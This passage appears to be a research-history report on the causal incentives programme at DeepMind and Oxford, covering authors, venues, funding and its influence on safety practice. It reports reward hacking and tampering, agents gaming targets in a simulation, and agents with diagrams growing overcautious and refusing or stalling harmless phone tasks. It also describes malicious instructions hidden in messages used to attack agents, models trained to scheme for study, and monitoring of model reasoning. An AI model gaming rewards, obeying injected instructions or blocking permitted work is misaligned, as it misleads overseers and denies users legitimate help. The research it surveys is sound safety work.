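University researchers led 12 of the original 20 papers and DeepMind staff led eight, if the 2020 paper counts as Carey's because his name comes first. Everitt co-wrote 11 of the 12 university-led papers.

Two Oxford doctoral students, Lewis Hammond and James Fox, led all four listed papers on games and the software for them, and the Oxford computer scientists Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge co-wrote all four. Everitt co-wrote three and helped supervise Fox's doctorate. No Google DeepMind researcher co-wrote the two later papers on interventions in causal games and on agents who disagree about the game.

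Doctoral students also wrote much of the work on ethical concepts. Francis Rhys Ward led the papers on deception and intention at Imperial, and Carey led the one on human control while studying for a doctorate in statistics at Oxford. The papers on harm and fairness are exceptions. Jonathan Richens, first author of the paper defining harm, was at DeepMind by the time it appeared at NeurIPS. For the fairness paper, Ashurst was at both Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and two of her three co-authors worked at DeepMind.

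DeepMind staff led the work on detecting agents and on what capable agents must know. Matt MacDermott, a doctoral student at Imperial College London, co-authored *Discovering Agents* and led the papers on decision theories and on measuring goal-directedness.

Farquhar worked on training methods at Oxford, where he proposed path-specific objectives, and later at Google DeepMind, where he proposed MONA. Langlois had worked at a university and at DeepMind at the same time, and Carey was an intern at DeepMind from July to October 2022. *Agent Incentives*, which set out the theory of incentives, had three joint first authors from DeepMind and universities.

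The division of labour is clearest for games and least clear for the training methods and the original theory, though author order is only a rough guide to who had the ideas. All four 2025 papers in the table have first authors at Google DeepMind. This may be partly because Carey and Fox had finished their theses in 2024, although Ward continued to co-write papers on causal games and on eliciting latent knowledge.

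### Venues and prizes

Five of the 20 listed papers appeared at AAAI, a general AI conference, two at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, and one at UAI, a conference on reasoning under uncertainty. AAAI put *Agent Incentives* in its track on the philosophy and ethics of AI, although the paper is mostly definitions and theorems. The reward tampering paper appeared in the philosophy journal *Synthese*.

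None of the papers from 2019 to 2021 appeared at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the main machine learning conferences. Six of the later papers in the table did, and Richens led three of them. The paper on agents with many goals appeared at ICML as *General Agents Need World Models*, according to ML Anthology's page on Jonathan Richens. The page also shows that AAAI reprinted the abstract of *Discovering Agents* in 2024, a year after the journal version.

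The list includes two prizes. *On Imperfect Recall*, which had no company authors, won an award at TARK. *Robust Agents*, which had no university authors, received an honourable mention in ICLR's 2024 outstanding paper awards.

### Explaining the work to others

In 2021 Everitt and colleagues posted a summary of two years of results on DeepMind's safety blog and on a forum for AI safety researchers. They also launched the group's website and released a package for drawing the diagrams. AI Safety Fundamentals, a set of introductory courses, later offered the post in audio form.

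In the forum discussion, one reader asked whether every multi-agent diagram has a subgame perfect equilibrium. A group member answered using the distinction between mixed and behavioural policies, which the group later developed in *On Imperfect Recall*. Another reader suggested research on policies that operate along only some causal paths, and the group replied that it looked relevant to a project under way.

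At the 2023 UAI tutorial, Everitt taught causality and generalisation, Carey taught fairness, manipulation and human control, and Fox taught agents and games. That year, the Causal Incentives Working Group also presented the work in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. Hammond is the first author of the post on causality, Everitt of the one on incentives and Ward of the one after that. The group tried to keep jargon to a minimum so that researchers from other fields could follow the series.

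Members also criticised one another's work in public. When Kenton and colleagues announced *Discovering Agents* on the forum in August 2022, Carey commented that their test works only if an analyst already knows which parts of a physical system count as a policy. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts, or an ant's decision to fight. He doubted that such questions have right answers, and thought the paper showed how hard it is to identify agents more than it showed how to do it.

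Everitt replied that evolution plays the same role for a reflex as the designers do for a thermostat. He thought the diagrams were mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, and that it was "almost irrelevant" whether practical algorithms for inferring causes existed. That view fits the published work, which has many definitions and proofs and relatively few experiments on large models.

### Funding

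Only some of the funding is publicly known. In his thesis, Carey thanks Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, for paying for his studies. The record for Fox's 2024 thesis, *Causality and strategic reasoning*, lists a doctoral training centre funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK public funder. Ward and MacDermott were students at another such centre, for safe and trusted AI.

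DeepMind employed Everitt and the other staff authors, but the papers, theses and staff profiles do not show what the programme cost, how much of their time it took, why the company supported it, or whether anyone there decided to expand or reduce it. Legg co-wrote four early papers, which suggests some senior interest in the work. His absence from the later ones is weak evidence that this interest faded, since a company founder has many other reasons to stop co-writing papers.

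### Where the members went

The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. The collaboration continued, because Carey had left the institute's staff in July 2022 and the group's other Oxford work was based largely in the computer science department. Carey submitted his thesis two months after the closure. His CV, which still lists the doctorate as unfinished, shows no job after the DeepMind internship.

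Three of the former doctoral students now work for organisations that fund research. Fox was research director of the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre that houses several organisations. He now leads the AI Safety Science programme at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, according to its profile *James Fox*. Hammond is research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to the University of Oxford's page *Lewis Hammond*. The foundation makes grants for research on cooperation involving AI systems, and it still listed him as a seminar speaker in September 2026. MacDermott joined Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team in January 2026, according to its page *Matt MacDermott*. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had paid for Carey's doctorate under its old name.

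MacDermott came there from LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to develop AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Carey, Fox and Everitt's tutorial had mentioned Bengio's proposal for such systems two years earlier. Ward also worked at LawZero, as well as at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. He now directs Arrow, a new safety non-profit in London. MATS, a research mentoring programme, has a page for applicants titled *Francis Rhys Ward*, where he asks mainly for simple empirical projects, such as training models to scheme so that researchers can study them.

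Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of the reward tampering paper, has made a similar move within Google DeepMind. She now works on deceptive alignment and on tests of whether models will scheme, according to MATS. Farquhar and Richens also work on alignment at the company. Alexis Bellot, who led one of the 2025 papers, came from Elias Bareinboim's causality group at Columbia University. In November 2025, Everitt's public profile still listed him as a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who leads the Causal Incentives website.

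## How far the work entered safety practice

The safety argument for MONA, Google DeepMind's training method against multi-step reward hacking, comes from incentive analysis. There is little other public evidence that incentive analysis has affected how the company makes its models safe. The company's safety team summarised its research in 2024 and 2026, and neither summary gives an example of developers using a causal influence diagram for a production model. Researchers elsewhere have borrowed the diagrams, the software and the idea of an incentive, though often for other purposes.

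### What the safety team reported

In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) called causal incentives a "long-running stream of research" in their team, the company's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk. They hoped the method from *Discovering Agents* would eventually let researchers find goal-directed systems by experiment and work out what those systems were optimising for. They also thought that if robust agents need causal models of the world, some causal tools would probably apply to any sufficiently powerful agent.

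Shah and colleagues wrote that the research continued to inform safety measures that manage an agent's incentives, such as those based on process supervision, which gives a system feedback on its individual steps rather than on the final result. They named no particular measure, but MONA, which came out a few months later, fits the description well. They also suggested using the research to design longer-term consistency checks than those that existed. Such checks look for contradictions in a system's behaviour.

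The team's three "big bets" were amplified oversight, which aims to help people supervise systems that know more than they do; frontier safety, which includes testing models for dangerous capabilities; and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a network works internally. Causal research was not among them, but the team kept it going when it decided to stop investing in the science of deep learning. Shane Legg, a co-author of the early papers, was the team's executive sponsor.

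In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that the team now focused more on "landing things in production". Its one paragraph on causal research discusses how much experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. The paragraph mentions the theorem that general agents contain world models and the tests of goal-directedness in language models, but not incentives or diagrams. The team hopes to develop this work into a broader theory of "behavioural interpretability" and into practical tools for AI agents.

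Shah and Farquhar listed MONA separately, under amplified oversight, where most of the effort was going into debate between AI systems. They described MONA as a strategy the team had explored and did not say that any production model used it.

The team had previously preferred conceptual approaches that might work for superintelligent systems, and had avoided the immediate priorities of Gemini, the company's main family of models. Shah and Farquhar now think current models probably resemble the future systems that will speed up AI research, so progress in aligning current models has a good chance of carrying over. They also want to be prepared if Gemini models soon drive that research. Both reasons make it harder to justify work on idealised agents unless it also helps with the models the company is training now.

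In 2024 the interpretability team was concentrating on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features. These gave mostly negative results on practical tasks, so the team moved most of its effort elsewhere. Its work on probes, which read particular information from a model's internal activity, helped the company build protections against misuse into its production systems.

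Theory could still be useful when it led to something developers could measure. The team argued that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve sufficiently hard tasks, so people can monitor that reasoning for signs of danger. The team then defined a quantity, opaque serial depth, to estimate how far this argument applies to a new type of model. The nearest equivalent in the causal programme is the goal-directedness score, but developers can calculate it only for tasks that divide into parts.

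Some of the company's risk assessments cover subjects that the working group had studied. The third version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from advanced models, added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. The assessment of Gemini 3 Pro included tests of instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out what would help achieve a goal. Shah and Farquhar do not connect either example to the causal research. They note that most of their work on safety measures for frontier models is unpublished, so the method may have uses that outsiders cannot see.

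### The 2025 safety plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest statement of the team's strategy. Everitt, Farquhar, Kenton and Krakovna were among its core contributors, but its reference list, which runs to dozens of pages, contains no paper on causal influence diagrams. It does include a 2020 paper on tampering incentives that Everitt co-wrote.

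The omission is noticeable because the plan covers several of the same subjects. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. The working group had published formal definitions of harm and intention, but the plan cites neither. Its discussion of corrigibility cites Soares and colleagues and work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but not *Human Control*.

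MONA is the clearest connection between the plan and the programme. Shah and colleagues discuss it among "safer design patterns", which they consider helpful but not enough to make a system safe. Other designs also limit how hard an agent optimises, for example by having it accept the first action that is good enough or choose at random from the best few, but they expect such agents to lose too much performance. They call MONA the notable exception among mostly untested approaches, though its test tasks were designed to make hacking easy. They want more research on whether it can compete with ordinary training.

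The plan's assumptions help explain why it contains so little of the theory. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour measures that developers could add quickly to existing training and deployment. MONA fits because developers can keep their usual training algorithm. The plan leaves out agent foundations, the theoretical study of agency and rational choice, because the field is too immature for the team to be confident that it will help. Shah and colleagues don't mention causal incentives there, but the same reasoning would exclude much of the group's work.

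Causal reasoning does appear in the plan's discussion of interpretability. Researchers can change the activity inside a network and see how its output responds, and Shah and colleagues trust explanations that pass such tests more than those based on correlations. This research comes from a different literature and does not require a diagram of what an agent wants.

The plan and both summaries come from Google DeepMind, so they cannot show whether OpenAI or Anthropic uses incentive analysis.

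### What MONA owed to the diagrams

The influence of this work on *MONA* is well documented. Farquhar's team cited *Agent Incentives*, the reward tampering paper and his earlier paper on path-specific objectives. In the acknowledgements, they thanked Everitt for conversations about applying the "causal incentive diagram framework" to their work.

It is unclear whether the diagrams led to the method in *MONA* or helped explain an idea the team already had. Paul Christiano proposed agents that act on an overseer's approval in 2014, before the causal programme began, and *MONA* cites that proposal. The wording of the acknowledgement also suggests that the team had a method in mind when it applied the framework. Even if the idea came first, the diagrams contributed by showing precisely which incentives the method removes and which missing arrows the argument depends on.

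### Asking a language model to draw the diagram

The most direct use of causal influence diagrams to control language-model agents came from KAIST, a university in South Korea. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had an agent draw a diagram of its task before acting, so that it would consider the consequences of its actions and notice risks that a simple safety instruction might miss.

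1. The language model receives the task and a list of possible actions. It builds a diagram using functions based on PyCID, the working group's software. Some utility nodes stand for being helpful and others for safety problems, such as a breach of privacy.
2. A program checks the diagram for structural mistakes, such as cycles.
3. The program turns the diagram into text and adds it to the agent's instructions. The agent identifies where it is in the diagram and considers how to act more safely and helpfully.
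4. After each action, the model can update the diagram with what it has learned.

In one test, a user asked an agent to share their most recent text message, which contained a verification code. An agent with ordinary safety instructions noted that it should not share sensitive information, then shared the message anyway. The agent with a diagram, which included a node for privacy violations, asked for the user's consent first.

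The largest test, RedCode-Exec, had 4,050 cases in which an agent had to run or write harmful code. The table compares agents given a safety prompt with agents that drew diagrams.

| Model | Refused, safety prompt | Refused, diagram | Harm succeeded, safety prompt | Harm succeeded, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 46.9% | 54.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.0% | 48.2% | 45.7% | 33.6% |
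| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.3% | 50.7% | 42.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.3% | 34.8% | 59.9% | 52.1% |

The improvement was greater on tasks where an agent controlled a mobile phone. With GPT-4o, the agent refused 80% of the risky tasks, compared with about 26% under the safety prompt. When Hahm and colleagues stopped the agent from updating its diagram, the rate fell to 37%. Many of the dangers on the phone became apparent only during the task. For example, a user might ask the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, and the agent might then find from the messages that the friend was planning a theft. In the coding test, updating made almost no difference because the dangerous code was usually present from the start.

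The diagrams also helped some agents resist malicious instructions hidden in messages or posts. GPT-4o resisted seven of ten such attacks with a diagram and one without. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from seven to ten and Gemini 1.5 Pro from zero to one, while Qwen stayed at three. The malicious text sometimes led Gemini and Qwen to add incorrect nodes to their diagrams, so attackers can target the diagram too.

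The method roughly tripled the cost of each action, although using a smaller model to draw the diagrams halved the cost in the coding test without making the agent less safe. The method also made agents more hesitant. With GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completion of harmless phone tasks fell by up to 14%, mainly because the agents asked for permission before reading text messages. Hahm and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that these tasks showed no noticeable side effects.

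These results are good evidence that the procedure made 2024 models more cautious. They don't show how much the causal arrows contributed, because the agents with diagrams also spent more computation thinking about risks. The procedure also differs from incentive analysis as the working group practised it, which a developer uses to find out what training will encourage. Here, the model writes down goals it ought to consider, and nobody applies the graphical criteria to the result. A system with a harmful goal could leave that goal out of its diagram.

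### Other uses outside the company

Other researchers took an interest in the theory early on. Koen Holtman, who had commented on the redesigned recommender, thanked Everitt in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) for many discussions about the mathematics of incentives and the notation of causal influence diagrams. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the wider field, followed Everitt and colleagues' account in its section on agent incentives.

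Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" has similar aims to some of the group's designs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system that would help with research, including research on building more advanced AI safely, without becoming an agent. Either its training objective would not depend on its interactions with the real world, or people would ask it only counterfactual questions. In a causal influence diagram, such an objective would leave no path from the system's answers through the world to its reward. The counterfactual oracle in the 2019 paper relied on the same idea, but the similarity is not evidence that Bengio got it from the diagrams. MacDermott and Ward later worked at LawZero, Bengio's organisation, which is a firmer link.

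A closer technical reuse comes from economics. In May 2026, Benthall and Lujan extended structural causal influence models (SCIMs) to problems such as how much of one's income to save. In their simplest example, a consumer starts with savings b₁, earns y₁ and spends c₁. The amount left over is

a₁ = b₁ + y₁ − c₁.

With interest, this becomes b₂ = R × a₁ at the start of the second period, where R is 1 plus the interest rate. The consumer then spends everything, including any new income. An analyst can therefore solve the second period first to find how much each level of savings is worth, then use that to choose c₁.

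Benthall and Lujan changed the SCIM so that analysts could join and separate models in this way. They added limits on decisions, since a consumer cannot spend more than they have, and allowed inputs with no fixed probability distribution, so that one model can supply the input to another. A further extension covers repeated decisions and can include the cost of forming memories. They want to use these models to simulate public policy and design computer systems, and are developing software called scikit-agent. Their models so far have only one decision-maker. They make substantial use of the group's mathematics, but to model economic behaviour rather than to make a trained AI system safe.

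In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026), of the car maker Geely and City University of Hong Kong, proposed giving AI assistants incentives like those of employees. An assistant that performed well on tasks with verified results could earn more computing time, a better model or wider permissions. Su cites *Agent Incentives* mainly as a contrast, calling it descriptive because it identifies the incentives a system already has. That is a fair description of the graphical criteria, but the group also used them to design new objectives.

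Su tested part of the proposal in 240 runs with two language models. Prompts that mentioned incentives had no detectable effect on success. A policy that changed the resources available to the agent raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Success may have risen only because more computation helps with hard tasks, not because the models worked harder to earn it. In a separate simulation, the full system reduced the rate at which agents gamed their targets from 33% to 12%, but Su had specified in advance how the simulated agents would respond to incentives.

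### Disagreement about the programme's value

Alexis Bellot, who led the 2025 paper on predicting agents' choices, argued in April 2025 that the AI safety community underestimates the case for research on causality. Nobody can test an AI system in every condition in advance, so people need a theory to predict what it will do in untested ones. Bellot suggested defining a system's beliefs through its internal causal model. Under this definition, a recruitment system believes that age is irrelevant to job success if changing an applicant's age would not change its prediction.

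Bellot also suggested using causal methods to check an AI system's plans. Estimating the effects of a proposed plan is often easier than finding the best plan, which may be very hard, and statisticians already have methods for making such estimates. Developers could compare the estimates with the system's own predictions. Better experimental design could similarly help them work out why a model behaved differently in two tests. These suggestions make a good case for causal reasoning in general, but most of them do not need incentive diagrams, and Bellot presented them largely as opportunities for future work.

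Others think the limited uptake is due to a weakness of theory. In an online discussion about company safety teams, a participant defending interpretability research said they had become more pessimistic about alignment theory. They argued that most theoretical work in machine learning fails even though researchers can test it on real neural networks, and that alignment theorists are in a worse position because the advanced systems their theories describe do not yet exist.

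Another participant, who wanted mathematical guarantees for superintelligent systems, replied that good alignment theory should work on deep learning as soon as it appears. They named the causal incentives group as one of the few that had already done this to some extent. The experiments with CoinRun, GPT-4 and MONA support that view, because they all applied the group's ideas to trained neural networks. The sceptic's objection is stronger for the theorems about optimal agents, because nobody can fully check their conditions in a large language model.

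Production use is also an incomplete measure of the programme's value. Everitt said in 2022 that the diagrams were mainly useful for clarifying concepts. An engineer might learn from them to separate rewards that depend on later events from rewards that do not, and then apply that distinction without drawing diagrams. Shah and Farquhar still explain MONA by the incentive it removes. But Christiano's earlier proposal did not use the diagrams, so such explanations cannot show how much of the idea came from the causal programme.
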